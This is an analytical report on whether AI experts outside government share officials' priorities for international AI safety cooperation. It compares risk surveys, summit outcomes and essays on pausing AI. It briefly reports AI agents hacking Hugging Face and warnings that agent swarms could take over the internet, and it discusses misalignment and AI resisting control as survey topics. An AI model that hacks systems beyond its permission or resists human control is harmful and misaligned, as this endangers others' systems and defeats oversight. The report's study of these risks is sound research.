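# Do AI experts outside government share officials' priorities on international AI safety cooperation?

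## Who the experts and officials are, and how their priorities can be compared

International cooperation on AI safety means countries working together to limit the harm that artificial intelligence (AI) may cause. It ranges from regular talks between two governments to proposals for a treaty. Only governments can sign such agreements, but much of the technical knowledge they need is outside government. A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Researchers at those companies, at universities and at independent institutes study how these systems fail.

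In July 2026 a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) hacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. A promise to warn other countries of such an event does little good unless people inside the companies notice it, understand it and tell their government. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* listed the lack of private-sector involvement as one weakness of a warning system that the US and China discussed that September.

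Officials make the decisions, and they have their own knowledge, such as what a rival government will accept and what their intelligence agencies have seen. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues think that practitioners and policymakers, rather than developers, decide how AI is governed, so they surveyed 111 US national security practitioners for *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026). If officials and researchers prioritize different dangers, an agreement may leave out what the researchers fear most, or researchers may spend years on proposals that no government wants.

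### The two groups and the people in between

An outside expert is a person with technical or policy knowledge of AI who works for a university, company or institute outside government. An official makes or carries out government policy. People are classified by their current job, so the same person can move from one group to the other. Paul Christiano led a research team at OpenAI and in 2024 became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. The move made Christiano an official, presumably without changing Christiano's concerns about AI. Jack Shanahan, who co-wrote the foreword to the practitioner survey, is a retired lieutenant general of the US Air Force. Former officials like Shanahan can speak more freely than serving ones, but they can no longer make commitments on a government's behalf.

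Governments also pick scientists to advise them. They nominated the panel that advised on the 2024 interim International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. A professor on such a panel is still an outside expert, but one a government has approved. Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024) makes a strong case for talks led by scientists, but warns that these talks are subject to political influence and that policymakers can co-opt or reframe "independent" expertise.

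Survey samples also mix officials with outside experts. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, questioned 272 "international AI experts" in a Delphi study, a survey in several rounds in which experts see one another's anonymous answers and reasons and may revise their own. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the study's public summary, those experts included staff of the Korean and British government AI safety institutes and policymakers from national governments. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, recruited people who had posted AI papers online; 77% of them worked in universities or research organisations, and the rest in industry or the public sector. The practitioner survey includes academics and technologists from outside government. Because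 both "expert" and "official" surveys have mixed samples, the difference between the two groups could be larger than a comparison of the surveys shows.

### What counts as a priority

A priority is what a person or body puts first when it must choose. A list of concerns does not establish priorities, because a communiqué can name a dozen dangers without indicating which ones its signatories would commit money or political capital to. The word "priority" also covers three separate questions, and agreement on one does not imply agreement on the others.

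Much of the argument over which risks come first is about misuse and loss of control. Misuse is harm done by people who use AI as a tool, for example for cyberattacks or weapons development. In loss of control, AI systems act outside human direction in ways people cannot readily correct. The two can overlap. Saeri and colleagues had one category for people using AI as a weapon and another for "dangerous capabilities", which can do harm through misuse, an AI system's own conduct or accident. They acknowledge that an AI system helping to make a bioweapon plausibly belongs in both. Comparison is also difficult because governments mean different things by "safety". Chatham House describes the approach of Canada, the United States, Britain and the European Union as rooted in rights and democratic values, and China's as more explicitly concerned with sovereignty, social stability and national security.

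People who agree on a danger can disagree about which remedies work, and so want very different laws. Of two people who fear AI-assisted cyberattacks, one may want companies to test models before release, which is a form of risk management (finding, measuring and reducing the harm AI systems may do). The other may want to keep advanced chips away from a rival.

Experts' and officials' priorities can be compared on how far they think countries should bind themselves, and with whom. For example, a government may accept legal duties towards its allies but want only a hotline to its main competitor.

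### Forms of cooperation, from weakest to strongest

| Form | What governments undertake | What it costs them |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanging information | To meet and explain how they see the risks | Little beyond time |
| Warning of incidents | To tell one another when an AI system causes or threatens serious harm | Some secrecy, at an awkward moment |
| Shared testing methods | To measure risks in the same way, so that one country can use another's results | Some control over technical standards |
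| Non-binding norms | To declare in public what they will and will not do | Their reputation, if they break their word |
| Binding treaties | To accept legal duties, often with some means of checking | Freedom to act alone |

The order reflects how binding each form of cooperation is. A more binding form is not necessarily more useful, since a vague treaty may do less good than a warning line that people answer. A red line, meaning a use or behaviour of AI that is to be forbidden whatever its benefits, can be either a norm or a treaty.

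Governments can also stop at any point. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) point out in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* that the American and Chinese leaders ended their September 2026 meeting in Washington without a formal AI agreement, although US officials had already announced plans for an incident line. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the two sides then confirmed a channel for AI-related incidents and a dialogue for November. The channel and the dialogue are the two weakest forms of cooperation in the table. The international network of AI safety institutes handles shared testing. The Council of Europe opened an AI treaty for signature in 2024, but it covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law rather than the pace or safety of frontier development.

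Two outside experts who are both worried about AI disagree about whether to pause its development. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, warned in September 2026 that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months unless researchers agreed to slow down. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a research group, is at least as worried. In a second essay, on 30 November, Amodei called a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". The next day, Lifland (2026) replied in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to convince China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. Lifland thinks the United States should resume only if that failed and China seemed set on racing regardless,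 and then as slowly as it could without losing the race.

Lifland and Amodei differ on how much of the safety has to come from an international deal, mainly because of how long each seems to think a slowdown must last. Lifland thinks that making superintelligent AI safe with high confidence will take many years of slower work, far longer than the American lead over China, so the United States would lose its lead before finishing if it slowed down alone. If a year or two were enough, it could slow down alone and still be ahead at the end. Lifland reads Amodei as leaning towards that view, but admits that Amodei never quite states it. This reading may be too simple, because Amodei had written in the September essay that "global pacing will require cooperation with China".

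### Four kinds of evidence

Surveys are the best source on what individuals think, because respondents can answer without going through a press office. Saeri and colleagues collected answers anonymously, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues kept theirs confidential. However, the people who reply may not be representative. O'Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 researchers who had published AI papers and received 4,260 usable responses, all to a questionnaire in English, and people with strong feelings about a subject may be more willing to answer questions about it. The surveys also ran at different times. Those researchers answered in June and July 2024, the 272 experts in late 2025, and the US practitioners between April and July 2026. Part of any difference between them may come from two years of fast progress in AI rather than from who employs them.

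Documents such as laws, strategies and summit declarations record what an institution was willing to endorse. Because they are negotiated, they tend to hide how any one participant would have ranked the issues. If a document omits a subject, the participants may have been indifferent to it or unable to agree on it. *Regulating AI* (2026), which compares US state policymakers' priorities with the risks that researchers in human–computer interaction discuss, cautions that policymakers work under different constraints from academics. A legislator may leave out a risk because it falls outside the state's powers.

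Public statements can be attributed and dated, but speakers tailor them to an audience. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reported three positions expressed within three days of Amodei's September essay. Amodei wanted a global slowdown and continued limits on chip sales to China. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman complained of "fearmongering" and said all parties should work together. President Trump described the calls for the US government to slow AI development as part of a "SICK conspiracy". Qazinform's *US, China agree to establish AI security framework ahead of Washington summit* reported that a week later Trump's treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, listed uncontrollable autonomous agents among the threats for which the United States and China should define shared protocols. The two governments announced a channel on 26 September,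 although Trump's statement, read as the American position, would have suggested there would be none.

That is why it helps to look at conduct, meaning what people sign, fund, forbid or build when they have to give something up to do it. But an agreement shows what both sides would accept, which may fall well short of what either wanted. The September summit also dealt with tariffs, rare earths and military communications, so outsiders cannot tell how much the AI channel was worth to each side. There is also more conduct to examine for officials, who have a long record on international agreements, than for university researchers, who have no treaties to sign or refuse. Surveys have the opposite problem, because researchers are easy to find through their papers and serving officials are hard to reach.

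### Why "one worry" and "top three" percentages do not mix

O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and gave them a blank box for the answer. Saeri and colleagues asked their panel to choose three risks from a list of 24. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked practitioners to rank their top three from a list of threats to US national security. Each method yields a percentage for each risk, but the percentages are not directly comparable because the questions and answer options differed.

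If 100 people all worried most about cyberattacks, then job losses, then loss of control, loss of control would score 0% when each person named one worry and 100% when each named three, even though their views were the same. The percentages add up to 300% when everyone makes three choices and 100% when everyone names one thing. O'Donovan and colleagues' percentages add up to slightly more than 100% because they allowed an answer to count under as many as three headings.

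The length of the list also affects the results. If people ticked three risks at random, each risk would be picked by about 12.5% of them from a list of 24, but by about 37.5% from a list of eight. A list can remind people of dangers they would not have thought of, and its order can influence their choices. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues did not shuffle their list, and they acknowledge this problem with its order.

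When respondents answer in their own words, researchers create the categories afterwards. O'Donovan and colleagues sorted 3,718 answers into 51 codes and separated "malicious use", meaning deliberate harm, from "misuse", meaning incorrect or inappropriate use. Another team might have merged the two and reported one much larger category of concern.

The meanings of words like "catastrophic" also vary between studies. Saeri and colleagues set the threshold at, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. They note that an earlier forecasting tournament set it at 800 million deaths, so the two studies' probabilities are hardly comparable.

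The rankings of risks within each study are safer to compare, though they also depend on how finely the researchers divided the categories. If a risk ranks near the top for one group and near the bottom for the other, under several wordings and in more than one kind of evidence, the difference is probably real. A ten-point gap between two surveys may not reflect any real difference in priorities.

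### Studies that ask both groups

Researchers could compare outside experts' and officials' priorities directly by asking both groups the same questions and reporting their answers separately, but few studies do this. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports that surveys on AI usually target one audience: the general public, AI experts, or elites such as executives and policymakers.

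*Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a Delphi study on European AI policy, comes closest to a direct comparison. The researchers put the same questions, including how likely and how desirable global treaties or governance bodies would be, to academics, think-tank staff, people from industry, and policymakers from the European Commission and Parliament. But they invited 203 people and received 22 responses in the first round and 19 in the second, including five from policymakers each time. The tables also pool everyone's answers. Even if they showed policymakers separately, one policymaker changing an answer would move that group's result by 20 percentage points.

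The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) has a large enough sample, with more than 1,300 respondents from universities, business, government and elsewhere, surveyed in August and September 2025. It also breaks down its rankings by type of respondent, so government and academic answers can be compared. But it covers 33 global risks, from economic downturn to extreme weather, and its respondents are not AI specialists. It can help show whether people in government and universities see global risks similarly, but not whether AI experts want the same agreements as the officials who would have to negotiate them.

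## What AI researchers and specialists say worries them most

No large survey covers both outside experts and officials, so each group has to be examined separately first. For outside experts, two studies published in 2026 seem to contradict each other. When O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London asked AI researchers for their main worry, only about 3% named existential risk, the danger that advanced AI causes human extinction or something as irreversible. When Saeri and colleagues asked specialists in AI risk for probabilities, they put the chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause a catastrophe within five years at more than 20% on average. Officials could cite the first figure to dismiss the danger or the second to argue for a treaty.

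### Researchers' answers to an open question

O’Donovan and colleagues found their respondents through arXiv, a website where scientists share papers, often before peer review. The net was wide. It took in theorists as well as people who study the uses of one particular system, and the respondents came from more than 90 countries, as a member of the team, Karanam, wrote in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*

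The team reports a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the questionnaire (7,595 of 99,516 people). Only 5,318 (5.3%) finished it. The team then excluded about a fifth of the finished questionnaires and analysed 4,260, or 4.3% of the researchers it had contacted.

No single worry dominated the 3,718 answers to the open question. Malicious use was the most common (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the loss of jobs (7.1%). Public misunderstanding of AI (5.4%), general effects on society (5.2%) and hype (5.1%) came next, so a fair number of researchers worried most about how other people think and talk about AI. Alignment and control, meaning whether AI systems do what people want and stay under their direction, accounted for 4.0% of answers, and existential risk for 3.4%. In another 1.4%, researchers wrote that nothing about AI worried them.

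The top two categories, "misuse" and "malicious use", are not clearly separated. Karanam, who did most of the sorting by hand after the team had tried automated methods, found that few people who wrote about misuse said who would do what to whom. The "misuse" category was for incorrect or inappropriate use, but one answer in it described a powerful tool that could fall into "the wrong hands", which sounds more like malice. "Malicious use" covers any deliberate harm by criminals or members of the public, not just harm involving weapons. One respondent in that category was thinking of "bad actors, armed forces and profit-hungry corporations" and said outright that a rogue superintelligence was not a worry.

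The 3% figure is accurate for answers categorized as existential risk, but it understates concern about advanced AI and its control. Such concerns were split among at least five categories: alignment and control (4.0%), existential risk (3.4%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%). Because one answer could count in up to three categories, the share of researchers who raised at least one of the five is between 4% and 12%. It is probably nearer 12%, because another set of categories overlapped little. The shares for malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use add up to about 27%, and O’Donovan and colleagues report that nearly 25% of answers mentioned at least one of them. Worries about advanced AI and its control may therefore have been about as common as worries about malicious use, although some answers were about milder concerns, such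 as people losing a sense of purpose when machines do their work. Karanam concedes that the 3% leaves out a larger group who worried about control or alignment.

The worries of researchers in firms and universities differed only modestly. Those in firms were more likely to name hype (7% against 4%) and jobs (9% against 7%), and almost none named the environment, against 2% in universities. They were also more inclined to think that the public worries too much about AI. About the same share of each group named existential risk. O'Donovan and colleagues give figures only for differences between firms and universities, so their survey offers little evidence about researchers in the public sector, who are the closest to officials.

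Researchers' expectations of the technology mattered more. About half (51%) agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most mental work, is inevitable, while 24% disagreed. The survey did not define the term. Those who thought AGI inevitable were more likely than those who did not to worry about existential risk or alignment (5% versus 1%) and much less likely to name hype as a concern (2% versus 10%). They were also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. A government that consults researchers who think AGI is inevitable will therefore hear more concern about catastrophe and more enthusiasm for speed, though perhaps from different people.

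### Specialists' probabilities of catastrophe

Saeri and colleagues recruited a panel of 272 specialists rather than AI researchers in general. Members needed at least two years in a relevant job, for example at an AI laboratory, a safety organisation or a government AI agency, or at least three substantial contributions to work on AI risk and governance. Some joined by invitation or on a colleague's recommendation, and others nominated themselves on a public form. Of those whose employer is known, about 69% worked at universities or other research organisations. Twelve people worked in government and nine at frontier AI companies. The UCL survey grouped all industry respondents together, so neither study can show what the few thousand people who build the most capable systems think, although they hold much of the knowledge that governments lack.

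The panel rated 24 risks in three rounds. Members gave their first ratings and reasons in September 2025 and could revise them in October and November, and 214 members stayed to the end. They rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 to 163 per risk. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to 2030.

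"Catastrophic" meant a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or comparably serious damage to things without a price, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. This definition covers very different events, since a $100 billion loss would be a grave disaster but far less severe than extinction. The researchers first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it because some of the harms already cost more than that each year. They acknowledge that a permanent worldwide dictatorship might be comparable to a hundred million deaths rather than one million, and that panel members may have had different kinds of harm in mind when they gave a number for the same risk.

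The panel rated every risk under two scenarios. In "business as usual", companies and governments carry on as they are. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make sensible, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. These are the five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual:

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, business as usual | Chance with pragmatic mitigations |
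|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics (developers or states racing and releasing unsafe systems) | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | Between 5% and 10% |

The order within the five means very little, because their severity scores differ by at most 0.05 of a point and the margins of error on the probabilities are wide. The range for weapons and cyberattacks, for example, is 15.1% to 27.5%. Adding the probabilities together would not give the chance of at least one catastrophe, because the same disaster could fall under several headings.

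AI misalignment, the category for systems that pursue goals in conflict with human ones, is the closest category to loss of control, but it is missing from the table. The panel gave it about a 17% chance of catastrophe under business as usual, which is higher than the chance for false information. It missed the top five because Saeri and colleagues ranked risks by average severity, so a risk that is likely to do moderate harm can rank above one that will probably do little harm but might do enormous harm. Whether loss of control counts as a leading concern of these specialists depends partly on that ranking method. Loss of control is also part of "dangerous capabilities", at the top of the table.

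The chance of catastrophe from misalignment fell to 9% under pragmatic mitigations, and the expected severity of all 24 risks fell too. Eighteen risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual, but only five stayed above 10% with mitigations: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralization. The chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics more than halved, which looks encouraging for diplomacy because rivals could agree to slow a race. However, Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of the mitigations short, so some panel members may have pictured an international agreement and others a few domestic rules. They also did not ask which measures would work. High risks had further to fall, so a large drop does not prove that a risk is easy to reduce.

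Saeri and colleagues say that many risk-governance frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years as intolerable. They also say that their percentages summarize the panel's beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies. These two claims are hard to reconcile, because a limit on tolerable risk works best when estimates can be checked against records of past failures, as they can for dams. Misalignment has no such record, and the panel disagreed most sharply about this kind of risk and about how likely the worst outcomes are.

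There was more agreement about who should act. On a scale from 1 ("not at all responsible") to 5 ("primarily responsible"), developers of general-purpose AI had a median score of 4 or 5 for nearly all the risks. Governments, regulators and standards bodies, which the study treats as one group, had the same scores for most of the risks. The people who suffer the harm scored 2 or 3. One panel member disagreed, comparing AI to a knife and arguing that if the law blames the maker more than the user, makers will end up selling blunt knives. The panel was judging duty, ability and influence together, so a score of 5 for governments does not mean that its members trusted governments to do the job well.

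When all 272 people chose their top three concerns from the whole list, weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%. That is about twice the 12.5% that random choices would give, but almost three-quarters of the panel did not choose it, which weakens any claim that the specialists agree. Power centralization followed with 23.5%, then disinformation and influence campaigns with 22.1%. Dangerous capabilities tied at 21.6% with "loss of consensus reality", in which people no longer share a common set of facts. This question measures priorities better than the severity scores do, because people had to choose.

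### Why the two studies look so different

An older survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, helps to separate the possible reasons. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues. The respondents were AI researchers in general, as in the UCL survey, but they answered many of the questions with probabilities, as in the Delphi study. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI able to do every task better than people would turn out "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" in the long run. Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave such outcomes at least a 10% chance.

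The Delphi panel answered more than a year after the UCL team's respondents, but that gap explains less of the difference in their answers than it seems to, because researchers were already giving substantial probabilities of disaster in 2023. The median probability for extremely bad outcomes was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, and the share of respondents who put it at 10% or more fell from 48% to 38% between 2022 and 2023, even though ChatGPT was released between those two surveys. Neither survey of researchers in general covers the advances of 2025 and 2026, however, and those may have changed more minds than ChatGPT did.

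Estimates of AI risk depend a good deal on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard University event put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at about 50% on average before the event began. Grace and colleagues had asked nearly the same question, and their respondents gave a mean of 16.2% and a median of 5%. The Harvard organizers offered ranges to choose from and changed the wording slightly, but the gap is too large for that to be the main cause. Neither people who attend such an event nor people who nominate themselves for a panel on AI risk are a random sample. Saeri and colleagues say that their self-nominated panel may worry more than other experts, especially since most of the questions were about each member's own subject. Skilled forecasters, by contrast, have given lower estimates than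 AI experts. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 tournament in which AI experts gave a median 3% chance that AI would wipe out humanity by 2100, while superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, gave 0.38%.

The form of the question probably matters most. Someone who thinks that AI has a 5% chance of ending civilization and is certain to fill the internet with lies can sensibly write "misinformation" in the UCL team's answer box. With the same beliefs, that person would count as unconcerned about existential risk in one survey and as alarmed in another. Researchers will call many dangers serious if they don't have to choose between them. Grace and colleagues also asked researchers how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. The spread of false information ranked highest, with 86% saying it deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern, and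 more than 30% said the same of even the lowest-ranked scenario.

The Delphi panel shows the same effect within one group. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use of it came eighth when the panel chose its top concerns and twentieth when it rated severity. Competitive dynamics tied for first on severity but did not make the top five concerns. The rankings differ partly because everyone chose from the whole list of concerns, while only the relevant specialists rated severity. People can also worry every day about a danger they don't think is likely to kill a million people.

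Familiarity with AI safety research may account for some of the rest. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people, most of them academics. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) Respondents' beliefs fell into two clusters. Some saw AI as a controllable tool that will have no goals of its own and that people can switch off if it misbehaves, and they thought talk of catastrophe was overblown. Others saw future AI as an agent that might resist control, and expected advanced systems to develop a drive for self-preservation. Those who held the tool view tended to know fewer AI safety terms. Only 15% of the people who knew the term "scalable oversight", meaning ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors, agreed that we can always just turn AI off, compared with 41% of those who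 didn't know it.

Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research, which would mean that explaining it better might bring experts closer together. The evidence for this is weak. Respondents who knew about "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals will tend to seek the same means, such as staying switched on, were slightly less likely to say that catastrophic risks are overstated (a correlation of −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers). The causation could also run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. Field gave respondents short passages to read, including one by the computer scientist Stuart Russell on why advanced AI might be dangerous, and their opinions barely changed. Five minutes of reading is a poor test, but the result does little to support the theory.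 The sample also included no more than about ten safety researchers, most of them from the Cambridge fellowship programme in which Field did the study.

The Delphi panel is better evidence that knowledge alone does not produce agreement. Its members were specialists who could read one another's reasons in the second and third rounds, yet some still wrote that AI has no goals of its own, while others thought that misalignment might be rapidly catastrophic. Their disagreement seems to come from different judgements about what kind of thing advanced AI will be, which more briefing papers are unlikely to resolve.

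### The dispute over asking researchers for probabilities

O'Donovan and colleagues object to surveys that ask researchers when AI will pass some threshold or how likely a catastrophe is. They argue that these surveys mask the uncertainty and diversity that are normal in science, and help a few powerful voices fill the public debate with extreme promises and threats. They would rather policymakers and researchers worked on harms that people already worry about than speculated about future ones. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* had earlier reported that AI Impacts, which ran the survey of 2,778 authors, had received funds from backers of effective altruism, a philanthropic movement, who had also supported campaigns on existential risk. Some researchers suspected that this funding had influenced the framing of the survey's questions.

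Katja Grace, who has led the survey since 2016, answered such criticisms in October 2025 in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Grace wrote that funding for this kind of work was easy to find, so there was little reason to please anyone, and that much of the money went on paying respondents to get a more representative sample. Grace also compared the two surveys' response rates, 15% for AI Impacts and 4% for the UCL team. The comparison is a little unfair, because the 15% includes everyone who answered any question and the 4% includes only those whose answers the UCL team used. Counting only people who reached the end, the rates are 14% and 5.3%, still much higher for AI Impacts. Its invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", so most recipients probably did not know that the survey asked about extinction. Grace concedes that AI safety researchers, who often know of the survey, were probably more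 likely to take part, but thinks there are too few of them to change the results much.

Grace's best argument that worried researchers did not skew the survey comes from respondents who had given "little" or "very little" thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines. If worried researchers had flooded the survey, looking only at this group should have lowered the result, but the group's median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment was still 5%. That makes it very hard to attribute the figure to activists.

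The 5% figure for extinction is not necessarily a good forecast. Someone who has barely considered the question may give a number that only means "unlikely, but who knows". Grace mentions an experiment in which people first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then gave their answer as "1 in X". Their probabilities of extinction were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in the usual way. Grace points out that researchers have seen this effect only once, and that someone who means a tiny chance would more naturally write 0% or 1% than 5%. Those points are fair, but the exact figure is a poor basis for policy if a change of format can move it so far. The FAQ itself describes the experts' predictions as inconsistent and unreliable, and says it is unclear how many respondents had literal extinction in mind.

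AI Impacts defends the guesses on two other grounds. First, even a rough guess from thousands of researchers is enough to refute the old claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. Second, governments have to rely on some guess about how dangerous a technology is when they decide to hurry or regulate it, and the guesses of many informed people are often better than the unspoken guess of the official who decides.

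The UCL team's criticism is valid for headlines that reduce thousands of answers to "5%". It is weaker for the survey itself, because Grace and colleagues published the full spread of opinion and reported that most respondents saw some chance of both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. Asking about "one thing" also hides diversity, because it leaves out everyone's second worry. Nor does a count of first worries justify the advice to concentrate on present harms. How often people mention a danger is weak evidence of how much damage it could do, and governments have to care about both.

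### Which claims about "what AI experts think" survive

These are the five leading worries in each survey, in order:

| Place | O’Donovan and colleagues, one worry (2024) | Grace and colleagues, level of concern (2023) | Saeri and colleagues, top three concerns (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Malicious use | False information | Weapons and cyberattacks |
| 2 | Misuse | Manipulation of public opinion | Power centralization |
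| 3 | Misinformation | Dangerous groups making powerful tools (tied) | Disinformation and influence |
| 4 | Jobs | Authoritarian control of populations (tied) | Loss of consensus reality (tied) |
| 5 | Public understanding of AI | Worsening inequality | Dangerous capabilities (tied) |

The best-supported claim is that outside experts worry about people using AI to do harm. Generalists and specialists both expressed this worry, in 2023 and in 2025, whether or not they were given a list. The claim that they put weapons first is much weaker because it depends on the Delphi panel. The general researchers who named malicious use rarely specified what kind. Outside experts worry just as consistently about lies and propaganda, which rank in the top three of every column, though this seems a less obvious topic for a summit between nuclear powers.

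Most AI researchers do not rank extinction as their top concern, but they do not consider the risk negligible. In 2023, 68% thought good outcomes from very advanced AI were more likely than bad ones, and 58% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, so many evidently held both views. Field found that 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. Unless many respondents skipped one of the questions, around a fifth must have agreed with both statements, so sorting experts into believers and sceptics would misdescribe many of them.

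Experts disagree about whether AI may escape human control, so officials who hear conflicting advice on this point are probably getting an accurate picture of expert opinion. Specialists in AI risk take the possibility more seriously than other researchers do, but they disagree among themselves about how likely the worst outcomes are.

Researchers broadly support general principles for addressing the risks. Two-thirds of those in the UCL survey agreed that the people who create AI systems should be responsible for their effects, which fits the Delphi panel's view of developers. In 2023, 70% of AI Impacts' respondents wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority. There is less support for remedies that involve a trade-off, such as slower progress. Asked what speed of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 35% of those respondents preferred a slower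 pace, 27% the current one and 39% a faster one. Those answers are three years old, but they don't support the idea that AI researchers as a group were asking governments for a pause. Most respondents to the UCL survey also wanted advanced models to be open source, though the survey did not define the term. A government that wants to keep powerful models from its rivals would find that hard to accept.

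The surveys offer the least evidence on how far countries should bind themselves. Only 0.2% of answers to the UCL team's open question, from about seven people, were about AI driving international competition or conflict. The "regulation" category accounted for 4.0%, but it included both people who feared too much regulation and people who feared too little. Researchers may rarely mention relations between governments because they think the subject is unimportant, or only because they see it as somebody else's job.

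## Whom AI researchers trust to manage risks across borders

AI researchers rarely bring up relations between governments unprompted, but a few teams have asked them which institutions they would trust with AI. They tend to trust scientific and international bodies more than national governments, and they trust armed forces very little. Advocates of a treaty can cite these findings, though much of the data dates from 2019, three years before ChatGPT, and none of it shows whether researchers expect the United States and China to keep their promises.

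### Trust in institutions in 2019

*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports the views of 524 researchers in machine learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from data. In September and October 2019, the team emailed 3,030 people who had published at one of the field's two main conferences, and 17% answered at least part of the questionnaire. Respondents were more likely than non-respondents to be academics and had fewer citations. About 54% worked in North America, 33% in Europe and 12% in Asia.

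The team asked people how much they would trust an organisation to act in the public's best interests if it could strongly shape the development and use of advanced AI. The scale ran from 0 (no trust at all) through 1 (not too much) and 2 (a fair amount) to 3 (a great deal). Each person was asked about five organisations picked at random from a longer list, so only about a quarter of the sample rated any one of them.

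| Organisation | Average trust among researchers (0 to 3) |
|---|---|
| Non-governmental scientific organisations | Above 2 |
| An intergovernmental AI research organisation | Above 2 |
| European Union | 1.98 |
| Partnership on AI (a group of companies, academics and civil society organisations) | 1.89 |
| United Nations | 1.74 |
| US military (researchers working in the US only) | 0.73 |

Unlike the AI researchers, the American public trusted the US military more than the UN. In a 2018 survey with similar questions, US adults gave the military a trust score of 1.56 and the UN 1.06.

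Researchers also gave the US and Chinese governments low trust scores. Among companies, OpenAI, DeepMind, Google and Microsoft scored relatively well, while Tencent, Baidu and Alibaba scored below every American company on the list except Facebook. Part of that gap probably reflects who answered the survey, since researchers whose first degree was from the United States trusted Chinese companies, and the Chinese government and military, significantly less than those whose first degree was from China. The company scores may also be out of date, because OpenAI had announced its move away from non-profit status only six months before the survey.

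Zhang and colleagues describe trust in international organisations as high, but respondents gave the highest scores to bodies that could not run an agreement between the United States and China. The example of a scientific organisation was the AAAI, an association of AI researchers, so respondents were more or less rating their own profession. The intergovernmental research organisation was an imaginary one "similar to CERN", the European particle physics laboratory, which does research but does not police its members. Neither country belongs to the EU, and the UN, which includes both, scored 1.74, below "a fair amount" of trust.

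The same researchers did not seem to see the rivalry itself as an urgent problem. They rated how important it was for companies and governments to manage 13 issues over the next ten years, and "reducing risks from US-China competition over AI" came last, at 1.77 out of 3. The US public rated it 2.52. Yet the researchers gave about 2.5 to treaties against the misuse of lethal autonomous weapons, which choose targets and fire on their own once a person has activated them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that researchers may have thought the competition dangerous but doubted that careful management would help. The researchers may also have found a ban on one kind of weapon easier to picture than a general easing of rivalry.

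### What distrust of the military could change

Researchers' objections to military work depended heavily on the type of work. In a survey by Zhang and colleagues, 58% of respondents strongly opposed other researchers in their country working on lethal autonomous weapons, compared with 20% for surveillance tools for intelligence agencies and 6% for military logistics. On average, respondents slightly favoured the logistics work. Some reluctance remained in 2024, when O’Donovan and colleagues found clear support for more government funding of AI in healthcare and education, but much weaker enthusiasm for military AI.

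This matters most where a defence ministry leads a government's AI policy, because the ministry needs people who may not want to work with it. In 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a US Department of Defense project that used AI to analyse images, and Google decided not to renew its contract. Of the researchers surveyed the next year, 59% supported Google's decision, 9% opposed it, and 31% said they would resign or threaten to resign if their organisation took up work on lethal autonomous weapons.

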